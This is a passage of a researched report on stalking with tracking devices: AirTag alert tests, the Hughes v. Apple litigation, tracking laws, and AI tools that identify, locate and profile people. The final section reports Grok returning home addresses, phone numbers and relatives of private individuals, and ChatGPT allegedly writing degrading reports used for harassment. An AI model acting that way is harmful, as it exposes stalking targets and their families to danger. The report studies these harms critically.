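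Earlier data from Heinrich and colleagues are consistent with this. Over six weeks in the winter of 2021 to 2022, AirGuard sent 2,494 notifications to 1,325 of the roughly 30,000 users who shared their data. Only 29% concerned tags and similar accessories. Most of the rest came from ordinary Apple products, such as laptops that had lost their internet connection. These use the same network but are impractical as tracking devices. Users marked only 97 notifications as false alarms, but most people never respond to such requests, so that count is a poor measure of how many were false.

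A phone can improve the balance by using more information. Delano and colleagues suggest a score that rises with how long a tag has been nearby, how closely its movements match the user's, and how often it reappears in different places. A low score would produce a quiet notice and a high score an urgent warning. They also suggest letting people choose how sensitive the alerts are, as AirGuard does with three settings, because a person may need more protection in some months than in others. However, an abuser with access to the target's phone could change that setting.

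### What the standards group expects stalkers to do

The *DULT Threat Model* of August 2026 is the fullest public account of what tracker alerts should protect against. Delano and colleagues classify targets as well as stalkers, asking whether the target has technical knowledge, already suspects tracking, can safely get help from a mechanic or the police, and can safely use tools such as a scanning app. They also consider who owns the tag and whether it is on the target or on something nearby, such as a child's backpack.

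Whether the target can use the tools safely may matter more than how good the tools are. In one composite case, a restaurant worker has a violent partner who works for a technology company and insists on access to the worker's phone. An advocate at a domestic violence programme mentions a scanning app, but the worker is afraid to install it because the partner would see it. An alert on that phone could also be dangerous. Delano and colleagues suggest that such a person might benefit from reading a log of recent alerts on another device, which the Apple-Google specification doesn't provide.

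In another case, a university student gets an alert and finds a tag in their backpack. A classmate says he dropped it there, and the student believes him. The student never learns about a second tag in the car, so the tracking continues even though the alert worked as intended.

The threat model rates 14 kinds of attack, six of them as high risk, and lists a full remedy for only one.

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Risk | Remedy available |
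|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several tags on one target | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Tracking through the target's own tag | High | Medium | High | Partial |
| GPS tracker | High | Medium | High | Partial |
| Tags from several makers with incompatible protections | High | Medium | Medium | No |

Delano and colleagues assign risk ratings by judgement rather than calculation. They rate GPS trackers as riskier than mixed tags, although the two have the same impact and likelihood, and they don't explain the difference. They may have given weight to the GPS tracker's live, precise position. They also expect stalkers to choose GPS in rural areas, where few phones are around to report a tag, or because they want a device without safety features. Choosing GPS to avoid safety features would be method substitution in response to the alerts.

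The paper's table lists no effective remedy for mixed tags, but its text recommends that every manufacturer adopt the DULT protocol. Both are right in a sense, since a shared protocol would solve most of the problem but none existed at the time. Until one does, a target's protection depends partly on which brand of tag the stalker bought and which phone the target owns.

The threat model leaves out monitoring apps, connected cars, cloud and social media accounts, and gadgets large enough to spot easily. That is a sensible limit for a Bluetooth standard, but a stalker who can no longer use a tag can turn to a monitoring app or a shared account.

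Delano and colleagues warn that cheaper phones and tags could spread misuse to poorer countries. Many people there have older or simpler phones, which may scan for tags less reliably or not at all, and so may fail to alert them.

### Standards work and adoption

The IETF gave its group until July 2025 to submit a standard and a survey of how existing trackers work. The group submitted neither on time. By spring 2026 the IETF listed only one of the group's drafts, the threat model, as active. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers Accessory Protocol* (Ledvina, Lazarov and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the rules for tags, had expired in May 2025 without a revision, and the draft on how phones should find tags had not changed since June 2025. The August 2026 threat model still cites those versions of both drafts. Drafts expire automatically after six months, so expiry suggests slow progress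 but does not mean that the group has abandoned the work.

In practice, the alert follows Apple and Google's own rules. Their original draft, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Detwiler, Ledvina and colleagues, 2023), expired in June 2024, a month after the alert came out. The companies have since published new versions under another file name, and the June 2026 version expires on 27 December 2026 unless they renew it. They can therefore change the rules without the agreement of the IETF's group, which has to consult specialists in gender-based violence. But they had a working alert on iPhones and Android phones before the group had finished anything.

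The list of participating finding networks gives some idea of who has adopted the specification. In January 2026, Ledvina and colleagues listed only Apple and Google. By June they had added Samsung and Amazon. Registering a network is only a first step, and the June version gives web addresses for the service that supplies alert details only for Apple and Google, so it is unclear how far Samsung and Amazon have got in adopting the specification.

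The list understates the number of products covered, because many smaller brands use Apple's or Google's network instead of running their own. For example, Chipolo sells a tag and Rolling Square sells a card-shaped tracker that work on Apple's network. According to USENIX, the phone alerts cover all trackers that rely on either network.

Tile supported the draft in 2023 but was still missing from the list in June 2026. Its anti-theft mode hides a tag from Tile's own scanning feature so that a thief can't find it, but this also hides the tag from a stalking target. Tile requires users who turn the mode on to verify their identity with an ID scan and a selfie, on the theory that being identifiable will deter stalkers.

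*Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025), which reconstructed how the system works, found that people could get around this accountability mechanism and that it introduced new vulnerabilities. Delano and colleagues object that identifying the owner helps only after somebody has found the tag, which the mode is meant to prevent.

Apple and Google have some power over tag makers because a tag is nearly useless without a large finding network. They can require makers to follow the rules in order to use their networks, and the IETF group's charter calls for ways to detect tags that break the rules and exclude them from finding networks. Apple and Google have no such power over GPS trackers, which don't need a finding network. The specification's definitions cover small GPS trackers, but their makers would have to add Bluetooth broadcasts voluntarily, which Delano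 and colleagues can only encourage. A company that did so would probably lose customers who want secrecy to competitors that didn't.

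## What tests, lawsuits and new laws show about the alerts, 2022 to 2026

An unwanted-tracking alert protects a target only if it reaches her phone, she understands it and she can then find the tag. Researchers have tested each of these steps with AirTags. People suing Apple also allege failures at each step, but no jury has weighed their claims so far.

### Who gets an alert

Google announced in July 2023 that Android phones would begin to warn users automatically about AirTags, almost a year before its joint release with Apple. Apple (2023) pointed out in a court filing that people suing it had conceded this would presumably put Android users on a par with iPhone users if it worked.

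In a later test, Gerhardt, Fassl and three colleagues gave 50 people an active AirTag to carry. Half of them had iPhones and half had Android phones that supported the alert. All 25 iPhone users got an alert, but only 14 of the 25 Android users (56%) did (Gerhardt and Fassl, *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking*, 2025).

With so few people, the figures are rough. The true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 75% for Android and as low as about 86% for iPhones. But if the two kinds of phone were equally reliable, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

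The test conditions also made an alert more likely, because the researchers made sure that each phone's settings allowed it and the participants kept the tag with them. People who have no smartphone, or who have turned off Bluetooth or location services, get no alert. But Apple and Google can improve the alerts through software updates, so Android phones may do better now.

Most of the alerts arrived after the person got home, so a stalker could still learn the address, as Heinrich and colleagues had warned in 2022.

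### Other brands of tag

Gerhardt and Fassl chose AirTags as the best case because Apple's protections were among the strongest available. *Please Unstalk Me* covers more brands, using data from 14,739 users of AirGuard, the detection app from Darmstadt, and an online survey of 5,253 people. AirTags were the most common trackers in the AirGuard data, but Tile and Samsung tags were also widespread.

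How soon AirGuard could warn its user depended on the brand of tag and the kind of phone, as the table shows for 2024.

| Tag | How long it keeps one identifier away from its owner | Automatic warning from AirGuard on Android | Automatic warning from AirGuard on iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirTag | 24 hours | Yes | No, the user has to start a scan |
| Samsung SmartTag | 15 minutes for about eight hours, then 24 hours | Only after about eight hours | Yes |
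| Tile | Permanently | Yes | Yes |
| Chipolo, on its own network | Permanently | Yes | Yes |

The gap for AirTags on iPhones matters little, because the iPhone's own alert covers them. The gap for Samsung tags on Android is more serious, because someone could carry one for a whole working day before AirGuard could recognise it as the same tag. Tile's permanent identifier makes its tags easy to recognise, but it could also let anyone with a Bluetooth receiver recognise the tag's owner for years.

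AirGuard had also become slower to warn users. Its first version warned after 30 minutes, but GPS errors often led to false alarms, so the developers raised the default to 60 minutes and three separate places. Users who want earlier warnings can choose 30 minutes and two places.

In the survey, 19% of respondents said someone had stalked them, and 44% of those had experienced location tracking. That 44% is far above the 11.5% of American stalking victims who reported electronic tracking in 2019. However, the American figure covers a single year, while the survey asked about any past experience and counted a single episode of unwanted tracking as stalking. A survey about trackers may also attract people who have had trouble with them. The answers about hiding places are more useful, with cars the most common, followed by backpacks and purses.

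### Whether people understand the alert and find the tag

Gerhardt and Fassl also studied how people react to an unexpected alert. They told 19 people the study was about activity tracking and gave each a disguised AirTag to carry. Most got an alert within 24 hours, and the researchers then interviewed them about it.

The alert read "AirTag Found Moving With You", with a note that the owner could look up the tag's location. It didn't mention stalking, and some participants were confused about what it meant. Those who knew little about the technology often did things that could not help. One mentioned switching off the phone, which has no effect on the tag. Those who knew more usually tried to make the tag play its sound, then considered disabling it or throwing it away.

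None of the participants had a particular reason to fear being followed. A woman whose ex-husband has been threatening her might understand the alert faster. Gerhardt and Fassl want the alert to state the danger plainly, and suggest that companies may avoid this so that people don't associate the product with stalking. The risk of false alarms is a better reason for cautious wording, though phones could use stronger wording only in the cases that look most serious.

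The researchers then asked the participants to use an iPhone to find an AirTag hidden in the boot of a car. Many could hardly hear the tag's chirp, and some couldn't tell whether the sound came from the tag or the phone. An on-screen arrow helped those who had it, but it was confusing when the connection was unreliable. The search was fairly easy, since the participants knew there was a tag in the car.

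Small losses at each step reduce the number of people who find a hidden tag. Suppose four in five people who get an alert understand it, and three in four of those find the tag. Both fractions are invented. At the alert rates from the test, 60 of every 100 iPhone users carrying a hidden tag would find it, compared with about 34 of every 100 Android users.

### Hughes v. Apple

The main lawsuit over AirTags, Hughes v. Apple, began in December 2022. It grew to 38 plaintiffs from 20 US states, Canada and Ireland, who wanted to represent everyone who had been tracked with an AirTag. They alleged that Apple had rushed the product to market with inadequate safeguards. Their complaint described alerts that came hours late and that people did not understand, a chirp no louder than conversation, and tags that a target could disable only by finding them.

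At least one allegation looks doubtful. The plaintiffs said iPhones originally took 72 hours to send an alert, but the three-day delay Apple announced in 2021 applied to the sound the tag makes.

In March 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided which claims could continue (*Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' accounts are true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Chhabria looked in detail at five people who said someone had stalked them in California.

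| Plaintiff | Account in the complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| John Kirkman | His estranged wife turned up at his new home the day before he got an alert. He needed several days to find the tag, inside his rear bumper. | Claims continue |
| Àine O'Neill | She got alerts for over a month and never found the tag. | Claims continue |
| Hollye Humphreys | She ignored alerts for three days because she did not know what an AirTag was. Then she used the sound to find it. | Claims continue |
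| Roger Derick Hembd | He got an alert in March 2022. In September he heard a faint beep and found a tag sewn into his son's doll. | Dismissed, because the safeguards seemed roughly to have worked |
| Pamyla Luan | She got an alert that she did not understand. Two and a half months later, she and a friend found two tags in his belongings. | Dismissed, because it was unclear how the tags caused her injuries |

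Kirkman and Humphreys each had an estranged or former spouse to suspect, but by their accounts the alert meant nothing to them. If that is true, having a reason to worry does not make up for unclear wording. O'Neill's account shows how hard it can be to find a tag. One garage could not find hers, and another told her it would have to strip the car, at a price she couldn't afford. The police told her they could not fully help until she had the tag. She gave up her acting career in Los Angeles and moved back to Ireland without learning who had tracked her.

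Apple argued that stalkers had caused the harm and that a company has no duty to protect people from customers it can't control. It relied on a 2018 decision in which a California appeals court ruled that Apple owed no duty to people hurt by a driver distracted by an iPhone. Chhabria distinguished the two cases mainly by what the products are for. A phone has many uses and distracts drivers only incidentally, while an AirTag's sole function is to track, and the injuries come directly from the tracking. He also reasoned that a duty to prevent distraction could extend to the makers of maps, radios and cosmetics, while a duty to make trackers hard to misuse would not reach so many other products, and that Apple could stop selling AirTags without affecting the rest of its location service.

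He called the decision a close one. The surviving claims included one for a defective product. In California, once plaintiffs show that a product's design caused their injuries, the company has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account what a safer design would cost. A jury would have judged Apple's choices about delay, volume and wording under that test.

In the class action against Apple, Judge Chhabria dismissed the product liability claims from outside California in November 2024 (Law360, *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*). In March 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs represent three nationwide classes of people tracked with AirTags (Mealey's, *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple*, 2026), because state laws differ and each stalking case has its own facts (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking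 After Class Action Denied*, 2026). The named plaintiffs also could not show that stalkers would use AirTags on them again, which they needed to do to seek an order against Apple on behalf of the whole class (Top Class Actions, 2026). These rulings did not decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

### The lawsuits of 2026

After that ruling, people began to sue Apple individually. MacRumors counted more than 30 such suits in the spring of 2026, and Top Class Actions listed the case numbers of 16, all in federal court in Northern California. Lauren Hughes, whose name is on the earlier case, filed one of them. She alleges that a stalker put an AirTag in the wheel well of her car in October 2021, and that she moved several times and paid for a guard dog, a security camera and therapy. Tonya Harris, an Ohio sheriff, says she used Apple's Android app to find a tag under the carpet of her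 car in 2022.

These suits also quote internal Apple documents that the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained in the Hughes case. In one, Apple said its safeguards could deter malicious use but not prevent it. In another, it acknowledged that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations before releasing the product. The lawyers chose the quotations, but internal documents are still better evidence of what Apple knew than a plaintiff's guess. The first statement doesn't count for much against Apple, since no alert could prevent every misuse. The failure to consult is harder to excuse, because advocates could have told Apple that many targets can't safely act on an alert.

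The plaintiffs also say that Apple received more than 40,000 reports of stalking between April 2021 and April 2024, or about 13,000 a year. Even if all the reports came from the United States, the yearly number would be only about 3% of the number of Americans who reported electronic tracking in 2019. The reports cannot show how common AirTag stalking is, because they leave out people who never contacted Apple and may include people who had only been near a stranger's tag.

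In August 2026, two anonymous women reportedly sued Apple in federal court in eastern Michigan. They reportedly say that former partners tracked them for a long time and that the iPhone alert failed. One of them used an Android phone and objects that Apple was slow to offer a scanning app for it. These details come from DoNews' *两名女性起诉苹果* (2026), a Chinese news brief labelled as AI-written, and need confirming.

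*Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes the Oregon case from September, in which a Medford woman says her ex-boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car. She has an iPhone but says she never got an alert, and an inspection of the car on 6 January revealed the tag. According to her suit, the police have charged him with stalking. A conviction would establish that he tracked her, but not that her phone failed to warn her or that Apple was at fault.

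Her account doesn't contradict the perfect score for iPhones in Gerhardt and Fassl's test. A sample of 25 could easily miss a failure that affects one person in 20, and the test excluded phones with the wrong settings. If the ex-boyfriend was often nearby, the tag may also have spent much of its time in the near-owner state, in which it doesn't trigger alerts.

In another September suit, a Louisiana woman alleges that an unknown person tracked her. Her lawyers, Bradley/Grombacher, announced the suit in *Lawsuit Filed Against Apple Alleging AirTag Design Enabled Covert Tracking of Louisiana* (2026). The reports on the Michigan, Oregon and Louisiana suits describe new filings, with no rulings on the allegations.

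### Silenced tags and disabled alerts

According to AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026), a suit reported in October 2026 concerns alerts that someone turned off with the iPhone's passcode. The plaintiff wants Apple to adopt stronger safeguards.

Partners often know each other's passcodes, so a passcode offers little protection. Apple could require a face or fingerprint scan before anyone turns off the alerts, or remind the phone's owner some days later that they are off. Neither measure would stop a partner who can force the target to unlock the phone, but both would help if he acts while she is asleep or out of the room.

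The Hughes plaintiffs alleged that shoppers could buy "silent AirTags," modified to make no sound, on mainstream websites, and MacRumors reports that eBay sellers offer them. A silent tag still broadcasts, so a nearby phone can still detect it. But the target can't use the sound to find it, and someone without a smartphone loses her only warning. The buyer has also paid extra for a tag that is hard to find when lost, which makes innocent explanations less convincing.

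Apple can't recall a tag that somebody else has altered. Marketplaces could remove the listings, though sellers can post new ones under other descriptions. A better design would depend less on the speaker. For example, a tag could report a broken speaker to Apple's network, which could then stop showing the owner the tag's location. Whether this would work depends on how reliably the tag could detect the fault, and an honest owner with a damaged tag would lose the use of it.

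### Laws against secret tracking

New South Wales has gone further than most places in writing laws for trackers. The NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government cracking down on domestic violence offenders and organised criminals* announced a bill in 2026 in response to the Crime Commission's Project Hakea. The government says that stalking under the existing law requires the victim to fear physical or mental harm. So a man who hides a tracker well enough commits no stalking offence, because his target doesn't know she has anything to fear.

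The bill would make it an offence to monitor someone covertly in a way that a reasonable person would expect to frighten the victim if they knew about it. The government says it would not criminalise parents who follow a child's social media for safety, or people who follow an account out of genuine interest. The change is sensible, because otherwise the stalkers who hide their monitoring best would be the hardest to convict. But someone still has to find the tracker before the police can charge anyone, and the bill would not make that more likely.

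It would also become an offence to direct someone else to stalk on one's behalf. Project Hakea had found that some private investigators and "spy stores" offered illegal surveillance, so an abuser could pay somebody else to do the tracking. A further offence would cover advertising that encourages the unlawful use of a surveillance device, even if the seller did not intend such use. The law already bans supplying a device intending the buyer to use it unlawfully, but intent is hard to prove. It would be much easier to prosecute a seller over an advertisement that promises to catch a cheating wife. As with stalkerware, sellers could respond by changing their advertisements but not their products.

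The Crime Commission had recommended buyer records and limits on trackers without anti-stalking features, but the announcement of the bill mentions neither. Those measures would have done more about GPS trackers.

The announcement also overstates some of the evidence. In it, Hannah Tonkin, the state's Women's Safety Commissioner, says that one in four buyers had a criminal history of domestic violence. That figure includes everyone police had suspected, and far fewer buyers had been charged.

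Tracking laws differ in what they forbid. *Please Unstalk Me* notes that Texas forbids anyone to attach a GPS tracking device to a vehicle without the owner's consent. This rule is easy to apply because the police need only show who attached the tracker and who owns the car. But it doesn't cover a tag in a handbag, and it offers little protection to a woman whose husband co-owns the car. The New South Wales bill avoids both gaps because its test is how the monitoring would affect the victim, but a court then has to decide what a reasonable person would fear. *Please Unstalk Me* also reviewed the laws of five European countries and found that only France explicitly forbids tracking someone's location, with a penalty of up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €45,000.

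California also bans using an electronic device to track a person. The Hughes plaintiffs tried to apply that law to Apple, which replied that it had not tracked anybody. The judge allowed only the negligence and defective design claims to continue. Tracking laws generally apply to the person who does the tracking, so anyone who wants to hold the maker responsible has to challenge the product's design.

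### Whether the alerts expose stalkers who would otherwise stay hidden

Apple's main reply to its critics is that the alerts work. In its 2023 filing, Apple argued that in nearly every incident in the Hughes complaint, the plaintiffs had found the tag because of one or more of its safeguards. It added that its records had often helped police identify the stalker. In Hembd's case, the last four digits of the phone number linked to the tag matched his wife's, and prosecutors brought charges.

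The claim about the plaintiffs is probably accurate, but it is weak evidence of how often the alerts succeed. People can sue over an AirTag only if they know about it, so almost all plaintiffs are people who found one, and those whose phones never warned them are mostly missing. The test by Gerhardt and Fassl is a much better guide because the researchers knew about every tag.

The comparison with GPS trackers is a stronger argument for Apple. If a stalker buys an AirTag instead of a GPS tracker, his target is much more likely to find out. Suppose that 5 in 100 people find a hidden GPS tracker, as in the earlier example, and that 34 in 100 Android users find a hidden AirTag. Of every 100 targets, 95 would not find a GPS tracker and 66 would not find an AirTag. AirTags would then leave more people secretly tracked only if they increased the number of people tracked by more than about 44%.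 For iPhone users, if 60 in 100 find the tag, the number would have to more than double. The evidence from 2021 to 2024 suggests that most people who misused AirTags were already stalking somebody, so increases of that size seem unlikely.

That calculation depends on invented numbers and ignores what the stalker learns before the target finds the tag. It also doesn't address the question in the lawsuits, because an AirTag can be better for targets than a GPS tracker and still be worse than an AirTag with earlier alerts, clearer wording and a louder sound. Apple's improvements since 2021 show that some changes were possible, although false alarms limit how early the alert can come.

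Lawsuits could end up punishing the companies with the best safeguards. Alerts tell people they are being tracked, which enables them to sue, whereas people tracked by a silent GPS device rarely learn enough to sue its maker. Apple noted that the same lawyers, in a separate suit against Tile, had cited a reviewer who thought Apple took stalking more seriously than Tile did. But safeguards can also help a company in court, as the judge dismissed Hembd's claims because the safeguards seemed to have worked. His reasoning about duty also covers anyone who makes and sells tracking devices, so a GPS company could face the same claims in California if people tracked with its devices found them.

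## AI tools that find and watch people, 2020 to 2026

In February 2019, University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime gathered 31 people for two days to rate the crimes that AI might make possible within about 15 years. They put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest of three groups, alongside fake product reviews and small burglary robots. Since then, AI has become good at some of the work of finding people, and can do it for a few dollars. In most of the documented cases, though, men used AI against women they already knew.

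### A forecast from before the chatbots

The participants were fourteen academics, ten people from police, defence or other public bodies, and seven from companies. In small mixed groups, they sorted the crimes four times, by harm, the criminal's gain, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to stop. Each sort used a grid shaped like a bell curve, so a group could give only one crime the top score. The organisers averaged the groups' scores and ranked each of the 18 crimes by the lower of two sums, harm plus gain or achievability plus difficulty of stopping. A crime with low harm and gain therefore ranked low however easy it was to commit. Fake audio and video of real people ranked first.

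The organisers published the results in 2020 and explained that participants had scored the harm of stalking low because each stalker concentrates on one person, not because they thought the damage was slight. They saw no meaningful scope for stalking at scale. But a crime can be widespread even if each criminal has only one victim. In 2019, 3.4 million Americans were stalked, so a tool that helped only one stalker in a hundred would still affect about 34,000 people.

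The workshop did not predict a number of cases, so nobody can check its forecast against later counts. Its assumption about scale is easier to check, because researchers have since measured how well AI does some of the tasks involved in stalking. A stalker may need to identify a person, find an address or current location, compile a profile, watch for changes, and contact or threaten the target. The best measurements are for identifying people.

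### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify the person behind an online account. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the correct identities were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent could decline to guess.

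| People to identify | Share correctly named | Share of the agent's guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users | 25% to 52% | 72% to 90% |
| 33 scientists interviewed about their use of AI | 27% | 82% |

Each attempt cost $1 to $4, which comes to about $1.50 to $6 per person correctly named in the Hacker News group. Lermen and colleagues say the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. They attribute the threat mainly to lower cost, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues.

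The 67% is probably too high for people who are trying to stay hidden. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page have little reason to be careful in their posts, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. The scientists are a more realistic test because their transcripts were released with some identifying details removed, but the researchers had no answer key and had to judge those matches themselves. However, the agent used models that are now at least ten months old, and newer ones would probably do better.

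The researchers also built a larger system that searched a fixed pool of candidates. When it guessed only if confident enough to be right 99% of the time, it matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An older statistical method matched 0.1%. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across film discussion groups, the AI system matched only 2.8% at the same accuracy. People who write about their work and home town seem to be much easier to find than people who write about films. The test also assumed that every account had a match in the pool. A stalker often can't know that, and if there is no match, any answer the system gives is wrong.

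This lets a stranger who knows only a username identify the person behind it, which cheap trackers did not help with. An ex-partner already knows his target's name but may not know about the account she opened after blocking him. Lermen and colleagues list a stalker looking for a known target's anonymous account among the threats they considered.

The agent named the wrong person for 25 of the Hacker News users, and up to 28% of its guesses in the Reddit tests were wrong. A stalker who trusts a wrong guess may start following an unrelated person.

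### Finding an address

A stalker who has a name may not need an agent. Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* describes a test in which journalists gave the free version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and a correct workplace for four. In about a dozen other cases it gave details of different people, often with similar names, and it flatly refused only once.

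Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, dates the test to December 2025 and blames data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information. Most of the addresses were already in people-search databases, which Dupré describes as crowded and hard to use. With Grok, the user didn't have to sort through them. Money was never much of an obstacle, so Grok mainly helped a stalker by saving time and removing the need to know that such databases exist.

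ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similarly simple requests in the same test, so the result reflects one company's choices in late 2025 more than the limits of the technology. The 33 names weren't a random sample, and the 30% hit rate could be quite different for people who rent, move often or share a common name. Still, 30% is a high rate for a free tool that takes no skill to use and gives home addresses to anyone who asks.

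Photographs can reveal a person's location even when databases still list an old address. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested AI models on 500 real photographs in six categories, including selfies taken in private places, and concludes that the models could infer a home address or neighbourhood from them. It gives two reasons: the models combine visual clues with broad knowledge of the world, and they have no built-in mechanism to avoid clues that reveal something private. The photographs were chosen to cover different privacy risks, so they don't represent what people ordinarily post.

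*GEO-Detective* (2025) went further and tested an agent that could combine its own reasoning with outside tools, such as image search. This is closer to how a determined person would work, since a single glance at a photo often isn't enough. People are usually advised to strip the hidden GPS data from a photo before posting it, but this does not help against either approach. *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that the buildings, signs and street furniture are still in the picture, and proposes subtly editing those clues.

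For a woman who has moved to get away from an ex-partner, this is a more serious change than the Grok result. She can ask data brokers to remove her new address, but she can't easily control what her friends post or what is visible through the window behind them.

### Compiling a profile, and what people charge for it

Grok often returned more than the address the journalists asked for. Dupré reports that it also gave current phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses, and one answer named several of the person's children. The relatives' details matter because a stalker who can't reach the target often turns to her family. The journalists did not count how many of the extra details were right, so the test measures Grok's profiling less well than its ability to find addresses.

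People sell similar work on dark web forums. Kaspersky (2026) found doxxing services there that dig up and hand over someone's private information for between $50 and $4,000. In its survey of 7,600 people in 19 countries, 5.4% said somebody had doxxed them and 8.5% said they had experienced digital stalking.

The cheapest of these services costs at least 12 times as much as the most expensive attempt by Lermen and colleagues' agent. The difference is similar if an investigator does the searching, since two hours would cost $100 at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani calculated for an FBI agent. In both comparisons the cost falls to a tenth or less, which meets the test they proposed for police surveillance.

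But these prices are for different products. A $4,000 service presumably includes private records that no web search would return, and forum prices are what sellers ask, not necessarily what anyone pays. The $1 to $4 covers running the agent but not the researchers' work in building it. Buying from a doxxing service also means dealing with criminals who may cheat or blackmail the buyer, a risk that a person who asks a chatbot avoids. For a jealous ex who would never visit a dark web forum, avoiding that risk may matter more than the $50.

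### Watching somebody's movements

The best evidence on how AI tools are used to watch people comes from American police officers' misuse of licence plate readers. Flock, the largest American plate-reader company, runs more than 120,000 roadside cameras that use AI image recognition to read the plates of passing cars, and an officer can type in a plate to see where the car has been. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers or charged with doing so. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

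In a later case, a query of the system showed that Christopher Goodson, an officer in Haines City, Florida, had searched for his estranged wife's car 717 times between September 2024 and June 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Affidavit* (2026). He made 610 of these searches in the last five months of 2025, including 280 in September, or more than nine a day. The reasons he entered included road rage, theft and drug possession, but investigators found that his wife had never been part of a criminal investigation. Goodson said he wanted to know where his children were when they were with her. Police arrested him in August 2026 on charges of computer misuse and official misconduct.

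His total is far from the highest. The table lists some others, mostly from the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), a running list kept by a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras.

| Officer's department | Whom he allegedly searched for | Searches | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufkin, Texas | Ex-girlfriend and people she knew | Over 10,000 | Indictment on 100 felony counts |
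| Greenfield, Indiana | Wife, ex-girlfriend and others | Over 6,000 | Over 400 felony charges |
| Katy, Texas | Ex-partner | Over 2,000 in 11 months | Dismissal and indictment |
| Braselton, Georgia | Ex-girlfriend and her daughter | About 600 | Arrest; he died before a trial |
| Pinellas County, Florida | A woman he wanted to date | 300 | Arrest |

These cases fit the definition of AI-enabled stalking because the cameras locate the car. But in most of them a person still typed in the plate each time, and almost nobody outside the police can search the network this way. Searching is also free for the officer, since the town pays around $3,000 per camera per year.

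Unlike a tracker, a plate reader lets an officer follow someone's car without ever touching it. Marci Bakely, the woman in the Braselton case, told the Post that she had taken her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for a tracker. There was none, so a tracker alert would not have helped her either. Her ex-boyfriend, the town's police chief, eventually told her by text that he had been using Flock.

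These cases suggest that removing the need for access to the car hasn't much changed who uses tracking tools. The chief had already gone through 13 years of Bakely's Facebook history and demanded access to her doorbell camera, so his searches look like a substitute for other ways of watching her. A few officers did target women they hardly knew. In the Florida Keys, a deputy allegedly used a plate reader to track and pull over a woman he had met while working security on a television set. The Institute for Justice's list leaves out any misuse that doesn't clearly involve a romantic interest, so it can't show what share of targets were strangers. Police officers are also an unusual group to generalise from, because their employers vet them and they know that the system logs their searches.

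Flock told the Post that it had 140,000 active users, so the 46 Flock cases in the Post's count come to at least roughly one for every 3,000 users. According to the Institute for Justice, internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases on its list, and most came to light after victims complained. The searches in the Goodson case had been in a log for almost two years when the case surfaced. The Post contacted Goodson's wife, she texted him about it, and he then went to his supervisor.

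The deputy in the Florida Keys case came closest to leaving the watching to a machine. According to a police report, he had put the woman on a watch list in his plate reader, Guardian, a competitor of Flock's. Flock has a similar feature that notifies an officer whenever a camera detects a chosen car, so the watching continues even when the officer isn't paying attention. Each alert covers only one car on roads with cameras, and the software makes no decisions beyond recognising the plate, so it does much less than an AI agent that could check many sources and work out what a change means.

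### Contacting, humiliating and threatening

Prosecutors have had the most success when the AI produced something the victim could see. Joshua Stilman, a Michigan man, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking after using AI to make sexual images of a woman from her public pictures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he threatened to send them to her nearly 100,000 followers unless she kept answering his messages. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year sentence for James Strahler, whose crimes included threats of violence and both real and AI-generated sexual images of numerous victims. The Take It Down Act is a 2025 federal law against publishing such images without consent.

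In Queensland, Australia, police allege that a man put the faces of at least eight women onto explicit pictures and displayed them on posters with the women's names and jobs, falsely advertising them for sex. Blackmail with intimate pictures is much older than AI, but the blackmailer used to need a real picture, so it was usually an ex-partner or a hacker. With AI, a few ordinary photographs from a public profile are enough, which helps strangers most because they were the least likely to have access to real intimate pictures.

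AI can also produce text that looks authoritative. In April 2026 a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI in a California state court over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he used to humiliate and isolate her. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her a score of 26%. The harassment reached her parents, friends and professional contacts. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with making bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

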